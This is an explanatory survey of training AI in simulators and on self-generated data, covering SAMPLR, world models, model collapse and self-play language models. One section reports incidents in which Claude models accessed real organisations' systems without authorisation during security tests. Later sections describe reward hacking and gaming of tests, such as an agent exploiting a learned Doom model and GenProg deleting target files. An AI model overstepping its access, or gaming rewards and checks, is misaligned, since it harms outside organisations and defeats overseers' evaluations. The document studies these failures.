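$$\bar{V}(\pi \mid \tau) = \sum_{\theta} \bar{P}(\theta \mid \tau)\, V(\pi \mid \tau, \theta), \qquad \bar{P}(\theta \mid \tau) \propto \bar{P}(\theta)\, P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden fact, and the bar marks the true odds. A curriculum replaces $\bar{P}(\theta)$ with its own odds. This makes no difference if the history already settles what $\theta$ is and the curriculum presents every value of $\theta$ at least sometimes. For example, the 90% curriculum would be harmless if a sign on the door named the right fruit, and the blocked aisles would be harmless if the robot could see the block before choosing how to drive.

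Jiang and colleagues used up to eight rooms, with locked doors that the agent had to learn to kick open. They compared random levels with a curriculum that favours levels with high regret. Such a curriculum can keep changing the odds of apple and banana levels. While the agent eats bananas, its regret is zero on banana levels and 3 on apple levels, so the curriculum favours apple levels. Once the agent has switched to apples, its regret is 10 on each banana level, and the curriculum swings back. Jiang and colleagues saw large swings of this kind. Over ten runs, agents trained with the curriculum did worse than those trained on random levels, whose average reward levelled off at about 1.0.

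A simple fix, called naive grounding, let the curriculum choose the number of rooms but drew the correct fruit from the true 70/30 odds. The agent then learned to solve levels with more rooms and to eat the banana whenever it reached the end. The ungrounded curriculum did less damage when the true odds were set further below 77%, because it then took a larger distortion to change the best choice.

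### Practising on hard cases with the true odds

Naive grounding works for the fruit because the hidden fact matters only at the last step. It works less well for ice. If ice is rare in the real world and the curriculum may not add any, the car gets very little practice on it. Jiang and colleagues wanted a car that practises on icy roads and still decides as though ice were as rare as it really is. Their method, SAMPLR, does this for the driving task as follows:

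1. The curriculum picks a track on which the agent has shown high regret, which may have much more ice than usual.
2. The agent drives, and the software counts the icy and the clear tiles it has crossed so far.
3. Before each step, the software copies the exact position and motion of the car into a second simulator. There it redraws the ice on all the tiles ahead, using the true odds given what the agent has met up to then.
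4. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator computes the reward and the next state.
5. The learning algorithm trains on that reward and that next state in place of the ones from the hard track.

The third step depends on a calculation. In the true distribution, the chance of ice per tile varies from day to day. It averages 1 in 16, or about 6%, and most days have little or none. After $N_+$ icy tiles and $N_-$ clear ones, the expected chance of ice on the next tile is

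$$\frac{1 + N_+}{16 + N_+ + N_-}$$

Suppose the curriculum has picked a track with 60% ice, and six of the first ten tiles were icy. SAMPLR trains the agent as though the next tile had a 7 in 26 (27%) chance of ice. This is far above the usual 6%, because six icy tiles make an icy day more likely, but far below 60%, because days that icy are very rare. After ten clear tiles, the chance would be about 4%.

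The method works because a policy can respond differently to each history. The curriculum may make some histories much more common than in real use, but this changes only how much the agent practices handling them. The best action after each history stays the same because the probabilities of what follows match the real ones. Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches its equilibrium, the policy is close to the best achievable on every track, including rare ones. Training directly on the true distribution guarantees near-best performance only on average across tracks.

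Each agent trained on generated tracks for 5 million steps and was tested on copies of Formula 1 circuits, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The return is higher when the car covers more of the track and covers it faster. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Ice in the test | Random tracks | Ungrounded curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
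| True conditions | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Under true conditions, SAMPLR and naive grounding were indistinguishable (the standard error of each is 6), so practising on ice didn't make the car drive too cautiously. At 40% ice, SAMPLR earned 195, compared with 75 for naive grounding and 43 for the ungrounded curriculum. It also did best at 60% and 80%, although no agent drove well at those levels.

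The ungrounded curriculum showed the agent too little ice, the opposite of the failure in the motivating example. Jiang and colleagues think this is because clear tracks bring larger returns, and regret grows with the size of the returns at stake. So a curriculum that favours "hard" cases won't necessarily make the agent too cautious, because the effect depends on how the curriculum measures difficulty.

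SAMPLR needs a simulator that engineers can reset to any state, which most simulators allow and the real world doesn't. It also needs the true odds of chance events. For dice and cards, the rules determine these odds. Elsewhere, someone has to estimate them from records, which is hardest for rare events. If something happens on average once in 10,000 orders, a log of 10,000 orders has a 37% chance of not containing it. In the icy-road test, the researchers set the true odds themselves and tested in the same kind of simulator they used for training. The test therefore isolates the error that the curriculum adds, but it doesn't show how well the method works when the physics or the estimated odds are also wrong.

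### World models learned from video

Writing a simulator by hand for every place where people might use an agent would take too long. A world model learns to simulate places from recordings. Given the frames so far and the agent's action, it predicts the next frame, adds that frame to the history and predicts again. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or an agent can move through at 24 frames per second, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind has used such worlds to train SIMA 2. Genie 3's successor came out in October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists sound, advanced physics, natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models among the successor's features.

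Real video grounds a simulator in a new way, since nobody has to decide in advance that details like shadows or puddles matter. But a simulation that looks right to a viewer may not be accurate enough to train an agent. If a simulated glass falls at slightly the wrong speed, the video can still be convincing, but an agent that learns to catch from it could mistime real catches.

Errors also accumulate, because the model builds each frame on its own earlier output. Suppose it gets everything that matters right in 99% of frames, and its mistakes are independent. A four-second manoeuvre takes 96 frames, so only 38% of them will be free of mistakes. If the model gets 99.99% of frames right, about 13% of one-minute runs will still contain a mistake.

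Random mistakes in the world model don't cancel out, because training selects for whatever earns the most reward, including mistakes in the agent's favour. Suppose 100 policies would each deliver 80% of boxes in the real warehouse, and the world model misjudges each one by a random amount, typically 5 percentage points. The policy that looks best will appear to deliver about 92% but will really deliver 80%. A longer search would widen this gap.

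David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2018 with a much smaller world model. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a network's imitation of the video game Doom, where the score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing properly. It scored about 2,090 in the imitation and about 190 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation more random, so that no trick worked reliably. The score in the imitation fell to about 920, while the score in the real game rose to about 1,090. Their method resembles domain randomisation, and the results suggest that a high score inside a world model means very little until the agent has been tested in the real environment.

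A world model trained on footage also learns how often events occur in that footage. People upload clips of crashes much more readily than clips of uneventful commutes, so the model could make crashes too common even without a curriculum. SAMPLR's correction is hard to apply to such a model. It redraws a hidden fact, such as which tiles have ice, while keeping everything else fixed, and a network that predicts frames may have no separate setting for that fact. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment when no resettable simulator is available, but in their own test they used an exact second simulator to keep a learned model's errors out of the results.

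### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed doubt that better simulators will ever close the gap. Their big world hypothesis, as the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023) summarises it from a talk by Javed, is that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. The agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on where it is at the moment. Suppose a robot can remember the contents of only 1,000 of a warehouse's 100,000 shelves. Which 1,000 it should remember will change with the season's orders, so it benefits from continuing to learn even if the warehouse's rules never change. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) develops this into a formal argument that agents should keep adapting.

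More computing power doesn't obviously help a simulation match the real world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an argument that the world grows more complex as the computers used to simulate it grow more powerful. A simulated market, for example, has to include competitors who have also bought faster computers.

Sutton applied the idea to ordinary jobs in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, when Patel asked how an AI system could pick up everything a new employee learns at work. Sutton answered that new employees become useful by encountering their own particular part of the world, including what their colleagues like rather than what the average person likes, and that no one can put all of that into a system beforehand. Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, and Sequoia Capital's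 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". They do not object to world models in general. Sutton told Patel that an agent needs a model of what its actions will lead to, but that it should learn this model from what actually happens and keep correcting it.

The hypothesis is about the size of the world relative to the agent, so even a simulated world can be "big" if the agent is small enough. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes building such worlds to study continual learning. In these worlds, a larger agent should always do better, and the best agent of any fixed size should never stop learning. A simulator like this could test Sutton and Javed's learning methods, but it couldn't supply the facts about a particular workplace that they say an agent must learn there.

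*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also sets out an opposing view, which draws on the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whatever data they learned from. If so, a rich enough open-ended simulator might converge on the process that generates reality, and an agent trained in it would work in the real world without further practice. But two models can represent ice in exactly the same way and still disagree about how often it occurs, and the fruit example shows how serious that kind of disagreement can be.

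The practical reply to Sutton and Javed is that transfer already works for some jobs. The robotic hand never needed a simulator that contained the whole world. It needed one that varied the handful of things that affect a grip, and the real objects fell within that variation. Driving offers similar evidence for perception. Liu and David report that pictures of rare street objects from CARLA, a driving simulator, improved detection on real-world tests. Their example for controlling a car is weaker, since it concerns following set routes inside CARLA. (Self-play has also produced capable simulated drivers, though whether they fit in with human ones is a separate matter.)

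These results count against a strong reading of the hypothesis, that simulation is a waste of effort. They provide little evidence about work where the unknowns can't be reduced to a short list, such as the new employee's job in Sutton's example. The robots that adapt after a few real trials are an intermediate case, because they learned how to adapt in simulation but still learn about a particular object from the object itself. For most practical purposes, the two sides may be closer than they sound, since simulation can teach what many places have in common but the rest can only come from data collected in the place itself.

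### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

Extensive training in simulators may also lead a system to treat the real world as another simulator. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and published an assessment of how the models had behaved. In each test, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

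Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed that real targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks that the models tended to disregard or misread considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly. One model investigated, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to proceed. A third referred to a simulation throughout.

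Anthropic didn't find a single root cause. One possibility it raises is that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would be a curriculum-induced shift in which the hidden fact is whether the world is real. Suppose 1% of training episodes involve real systems, and a model sees evidence that is 50 times likelier in the real world than in a simulation. Based on its training odds, the model should estimate a 34% chance that the world is real. If half of its actual work involves real systems, the right answer is 98%. If training had contained no real systems at all, a model that reasoned strictly from those odds would conclude that it was in a simulation whatever the evidence.

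The model's misjudgment of the odds that the system was real can't fully explain its behavior, though. When Anthropic showed other copies of the third model single pieces of the same evidence without the context, they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Some of the difference may be because they hadn't seen the instruction that called it a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so correcting its beliefs would not have been enough unless it became certain.

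Anthropic found that such biased reasoning is less common in its newer models, and that adding training environments designed to teach appropriate limits reduces it. In a simulated replication of the most serious incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for the model involved in the incident. In each of those harmful runs, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world. A safe test of whether a model recognises reality must itself be a simulation, and therefore has its own reality gap.

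## Adding outside data to a model that trains itself

A system that trains itself learns from records of what it did earlier in training. If it has no other data, its current behavior limits what it can learn later.

### The feedback trap

Jiang and colleagues use their virtual assistant, which now shops for its user on the web, to illustrate the problem. It finds some good deals on Amazon, so it visits the site more often and collects more of its pages. Retraining on those pages makes it better at finding deals there, which earns it more reward for going back. Eventually it stops visiting other shops, even if they are much cheaper.

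Suppose that after a few early visits the assistant expects to save 10% at shop A and 8% at shop B, while the true figures are 10% and 15%. It buys everything at A, so it can't discover its mistake about B. After a thousand purchases, it knows the savings at A very precisely but still expects 8% at B, even though it drew the right conclusion from its data every time it retrained.

The theory of performative prediction deals with models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. In that theory, the trap is a set of parameters $\theta^*$ that satisfies

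$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\left[\mathcal{L}(Z, \theta)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)$ is the data that arrives while a model with parameters $\theta^*$ is in use, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on an item $Z$ of that data. The model is already the best one for the data its own behaviour produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Earlier researchers mostly studied how quickly models reach such points and how good those points are. Jiang and colleagues argue that a system meant to keep learning has to avoid them. A bank's lending model can get stuck in the same way, because the bank never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

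The proposed remedy is active collection, which means gathering data where the model is most likely to be wrong. The shopping assistant, for example, might make one purchase in twenty at a shop it knows little about. Exploring more widely within a fixed dataset or simulator isn't enough, because it only changes how often the system sees what is already there. The assistant's pages and prices were real all along, so real data doesn't prevent the trap if the system's own preferences decide which data comes in.

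### Model collapse

A language or image model that trains on its own output is in a worse position, because it generates its data as well as selecting it. In the simplest example, real data follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of spread). A program draws $n$ samples from this data, fits a new bell curve to them and discards the samples. It then draws $n$ samples from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and so on.

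The fitted curve is centred on the average of the samples, $\bar{x}$, which is always at least as close to them overall as the true mean is:

$$\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + n(\bar{x} - \mu)^2$$

The left side averages $n\sigma^2$, and the last term averages $\sigma^2$, because the mean of $n$ samples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$ for the spread around $\bar{x}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the fitted variance, so each round multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/n$. After $k$ rounds,

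$$\mathbb{E}[v_k] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma^2$$

With 100 samples per round, an average of 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. A few runs that lose unusually little variance pull up these averages, so a typical run has only about 13% left after 100 rounds.

Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead, so the variance no longer shrinks on average. The curve still collapses because successive changes multiply. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise, for example, leaves 99% of the original variance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this estimate, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The mean also wanders, so the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

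Model collapse can occur when models are trained on the output of earlier models. In the early stage, a model loses rare cases, because a sample can easily miss them. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data. A model that matches its sample exactly will never generate a case that the sample missed, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

Fresh real data stops the decay. If a share $r$ of each round's samples comes from the real distribution, the expected variance satisfies

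$$\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}] \;\geq\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\left[r\sigma^2 + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}[v_t]\right]$$

and it settles at no less than

$$\frac{(n-1)\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}\;\sigma^2$$

With $n = 100$, a real share of 10% keeps at least 91% of the variance, and a share of 1% keeps at least about half. The exact values are higher, about 95% and 66%, because mixing two curves with different centres adds some spread. The minimum depends almost entirely on $nr$, the number of real samples per round, so ten real samples among a thousand generated ones preserve the variance about as well as ten among a hundred.

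Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. Each generation learned from passages that the previous one had written. When none of the original text was kept, the model got worse at predicting real text, and later generations wrote more of what the first model was most likely to produce, along with some passages it would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, which may explain part of the difference.

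### Replacing old data or adding to it

The collapse theorem assumes that each generation discards all earlier data, but old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) cites several studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues from 2024, that found the damage stays bounded if each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it.

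The bell curve shows why. If every batch has $n$ samples, the $t$-th batch makes up $1/t$ of the pool when it arrives, so it adds at most $\sigma^2/(nt^2)$ to the expected squared error of the mean. The total is at most $\sigma^2/n$ times $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots$, which is less than 1.65. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the expected loss of variance equals this squared error. With batches of 100, the expected loss is therefore at most 1.65% of $\sigma^2$, even if every sample after the first hundred is generated.

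A pool like this doesn't collapse, but it also never corrects the errors in its first hundred samples. Turgeman and Tirer worked out how much fresh real data it needs for that. In their model, as on the web, nobody knows which items are real. If batch $t$ has $b_t$ samples, of which a share $r_t$ is real on average, and brings the pool to $N_{t+1}$, the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

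$$\sum_{t} r_t\,\frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Any fixed share of real data above zero is enough. With equal batches, the share can even shrink towards zero like $1/\log t$, but not like $1/\sqrt{t}$. At that rate, the total amount of real data would still grow without limit, but each new real sample would eventually be too small a part of the pool.

But convergence can be very slow. If more than half of each batch is real, the error shrinks as fast as it would with purely real data, and halving the squared error of the mean takes about a doubling of the number of rounds. With 10% real data, it takes multiplying the number of rounds by about 32. This slowness is a good practical reason to keep detecting and removing generated text, even if collapse is avoidable in theory.

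Other recent papers seem to disagree about how much real data a model needs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that small proportions of synthetic data can cause harm, and recommends keeping a high enough share of real data.

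Much of the disagreement comes from how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model can improve with every generation and still count as collapsed. It can therefore be true both that a little real data prevents the runaway decay and that replacing real data with synthetic data increases error.

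All these results also depend on how people or programs select the generated data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) tested this with images. The researchers trained a model on 32,768 real pictures, had it generate 10,000 more, and added 10,000 new real ones. They then trained two models, each on 40,000 pictures from this pool. The model trained on pictures chosen by an entropy-based filter did better than the original, and far better than the one trained on pictures chosen at random.

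Training each model on the output of the one before may even help in some cases. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* models a chain of learners trained this way and predicts that they can settle on a stable, structured set of data. The result covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than language models, but it suggests that when learners lose variety, it is sometimes because they have found a simpler rule.

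### Models that mark their own answers

Self-play language models use a reward to choose which of their own answers to copy. This works only if good answers get higher rewards than bad ones, and the main methods differ in how they score answers.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the model do its own marking. They started with two copies of a language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems. The other, the Solver, answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers agrees with the most common one, the Challenger earns

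$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for writing similar problems. The Solver then trains on the problems for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

This method selects the problems for which the majority vote is least reliable. If the Solver gets a problem right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, the vote will usually label the mistake as correct, and training will then reinforce it. Huang and colleagues checked 200 problems from each round against answers from GPT-4o and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The 4-billion-parameter model got better at mathematics for three rounds and then sharply worse in the fourth.

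Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause and suspect a form of model collapse instead. Their smallest model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. (These figures come from a second check, with Google's Gemini as the judge.) This comparison is weak evidence against the effect of labels, since a larger model may tolerate more errors. But there is also direct evidence of lost variety. When Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero for *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, a measure of the variety of its questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It later recovered only because the questions became extremely long.

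*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to propose and solve puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. Running the program determines the right answer, so the labels don't get worse as the puzzles get harder. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

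This training started from one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. It raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which is 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the model had not practised directly. However, the method needs tasks that a program can check, and a program can't check answers to most of the questions people ask.

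### SPICE and the hidden document

SPICE takes its answers from documents. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, a project at Meta, used 20,000 passages of mathematical and general text from the web. One model plays two roles, Challenger and Reasoner, as follows:

1. The software draws a document at random and shows it to the Challenger.
2. The Challenger writes a question and takes the correct answer from the document.
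3. The Reasoner answers the question eight times without seeing the document.
4. The Reasoner earns 1 for each answer that matches the one from the document, and 0 otherwise.
5. The Challenger earns a reward that depends on how many answers matched, and the software updates the model for both roles.

If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the variance of the results is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. The Challenger's reward for a valid question is

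$$r_C = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(p(1-p) - 0.25\right)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

In SPICE, a question scores 1 if four of the Reasoner's eight answers are right, 0.82 for two or six, 0.37 for one or seven, and 0.04 for none or all eight. R-Zero aims for a similar level of difficulty, but its $p$ measures how much the Solver's answers agree with each other, while in SPICE $p$ measures how often the Reasoner's answers are right, or at least match the document.

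Hiding the document gives the Challenger knowledge that the Reasoner lacks, whereas in R-Zero both roles start with the same knowledge. In one example, the document gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the Challenger asked for the Moon's diameter. Later, it described an alien moon of the same size that orbits at 374,000 kilometres and exactly covers a star as large as the Sun. It then asked how far away the star was. The Reasoner had to work out that the star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, and therefore about 400 times as far away.

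The software draws documents at random, so the model's habits don't determine which topics come up, unlike with the shopping assistant. The Challenger still chooses the questions about each document.

Liu and colleagues reran the earlier methods and averaged the results over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning. They also tried a fixed question-setter with 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
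|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Larger, fixed question-setter | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

The fairest test of the documents is to compare SPICE with and without them. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them in the same experiment. Self-play alone improved on the base model by 4.9 points, and documents added another 3.2, or about two fifths of the total improvement.

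The comparison with R-Zero is less reliable. On the seven mathematics tests that both papers used, R-Zero averages 45.0 in Liu and colleagues' rerun but 49.9 in Huang and colleagues' own results, where it also beats Absolute Zero. SPICE averages 50.6, so it leads by 5.6 or 0.7 points depending on which R-Zero result is used. On the three general tests the papers share, SPICE is still 2.4 points ahead of Huang and colleagues' results for R-Zero, which makes sense if documents mainly add knowledge. Also, 20 of SPICE's 44 individual scores match another method's or the base model's score to the decimal, which is surprisingly many for separate runs and a good reason for an independent replication.

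### A few human examples

A small number of human-written examples can also guide self-play. Yu and colleagues modified R-Zero to create R-Few, which uses 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The Challenger receives up to five of these examples before it writes a question, and sometimes none, so it can still explore freely. The Solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. Each figure below is an average over nine tests.

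| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of the examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, about 11,600 examples plus self-play worked as well as the whole collection, but the smaller model did clearly better with all the data. R-Few also kept the length and variety of its questions stable, which suggests that examples help by showing the Challenger what a sensible question looks like.

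*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) similarly found that a model given labels for only the easiest 10% of problems, which then labeled harder ones itself in stages, outperformed a model trained the ordinary way with labels for all of them. The quality of the model's own labels rose from round to round, whereas in R-Zero it fell.

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 bargain over books, hats and balls, then retrained the model on its above-average games. Ten rounds of this raised its score against human players from 0.8 to 4.9. Training on 300 games between people raised it almost as much, to 4.8, in a single step. Two further rounds of self-play brought the score to 5.7, but a third made it slightly worse. So the human games greatly reduced the amount of self-play needed, but they didn't make self-play improve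 the model indefinitely.

### Is outside data necessary?

Several results suggest that outside data isn't necessary. Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero scored 49.9 in mathematics, compared with 50.6 for training on human-labelled problems. *MM-Zero* (2026) used no external data to train models that reason about images. One model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after the fifth. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) extends data-free self-play to open-ended writing.

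Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied the idea to following instructions. Their model wrote its own instructions and learned to answer them. It then beat the original model in 40.6% of comparisons, almost the same as the 40.9% for a model trained on an existing set of instructions. (The original model would beat itself about a third of the time, since ties count separately.)

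All of these methods start with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so "zero data" is not strictly accurate. Kuba and colleagues also brought in people's judgements through the reward, rather than through the questions. They scored the answers with a separate reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. In some earlier runs the game degenerated into nonsense, and with one reward model the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. The researchers fixed this by adding a second score, based on their own list of seven qualities of a good exchange.

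Five rounds is also a short run. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports 200 rounds of self-play on mathematical theorems, with a program checking every proof. Self-play still had problems that the proof checker didn't solve. When the question-setter was rewarded only according to the solver's success rate, it drifted towards needlessly complicated theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", and practising on them no longer helped the solver.

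Bailey and colleagues prevented this by tying each practice theorem to one of 3,323 target theorems that the solver had not yet proved, and by having a language model score each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. Removing either measure brought the degenerate theorems back. With both, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The targets came mainly from collections of existing mathematics problems, and the researchers refined the scoring instructions by reading the generated theorems for flaws. Much as in OMNI, the outside input that mattered was a sense of which problems were worth working on.

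These results suggest that long runs need some source of direction in addition to correct answers, but they don't show that every self-trained model needs a constant supply of human data. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even SPICE depends on human-written text, and describes fully self-driven improvement as an open problem.

### What documents leave out

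Documents enter SPICE only through the questions and their answers. They supply facts the model may lack and a variety of topics it might not produce on its own. The choice of documents also affects what the model learns. Qwen3-4B averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning with only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents.

The rewards in SPICE don't encourage a model to adopt the values in its documents. Suppose one document is a hospital's code of conduct, which requires nurses to report their own mistakes within 24 hours. The Challenger can ask for the time limit, and the Reasoner earns a reward of 1 for answering "24 hours". The Reasoner would earn the same reward if it had also learned to hide its own mistakes. The documents don't set the model's goals either, since the engineers decided that a good question is one the model answers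 correctly half the time and a good answer is one that matches the document.

Even a perfect verifier can't show what a model is trying to achieve. Absolute Zero runs Python programs to check whether the model's answers are right, but Zhao and colleagues report that a version built on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment".

Human examples provide somewhat more guidance, because the questions people ask reflect what they care about. Yu and colleagues found that examples from one field mostly improved performance in that field, so developers can use a small set to steer what a model learns. But the model is still rewarded only for correct answers. Any values it has come mostly from the human text it learned from before self-play, and tests of mathematics and general reasoning can't measure whether those values remain afterward.

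## Rewards that come from the world, from people or from a checker

Within any one task, a self-taught system has only its reward ($R_w$ in the training objective) to separate good behaviour from bad. If the reward measures the wrong thing, a system that explores freely tends to find unwanted ways to score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary search and have run into this problem for decades.

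In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, that could move across the ground. He wanted limbs that pushed or bodies that slithered, and he scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. When a 10-metre tower topples, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, so it averages half a metre per second without a working limb, and a taller tower scores higher. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

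Peter Krcah later wanted creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures scored almost ten times better than before, but when Krcah watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long, thin pole, and it fell head first while its foot swung up into the air.

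GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software, evolves changes to the code and scores each version by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely the output matched stored target files. One version deleted the files, and it and all the other versions then received perfect scores.

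Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Lehman and colleagues think it is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. They chose striking cases from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often it happens. It does show that the mistakes are hard to foresee, since each of these scores had looked sensible to a competent researcher.

Someone who notices the problem can usually fix it, though not always at the first attempt. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's unchanging inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that used their speed-raising tricks only some of the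 time, so some passed the test by luck. He succeeded on the third attempt, by tracking copying speed along each line of descent.

Gaming is harder to notice in open-ended learning. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish the ideal objective (what the experimenter wants) from the explicit incentive (what the software scores). When a search has a fixed goal, the incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective. In an open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something valuable, much as survival and reproduction led to human intelligence without rewarding it directly. Krcah could see that a somersault wasn't a jump, but an experimenter who hasn't defined a good result can't make that comparison.

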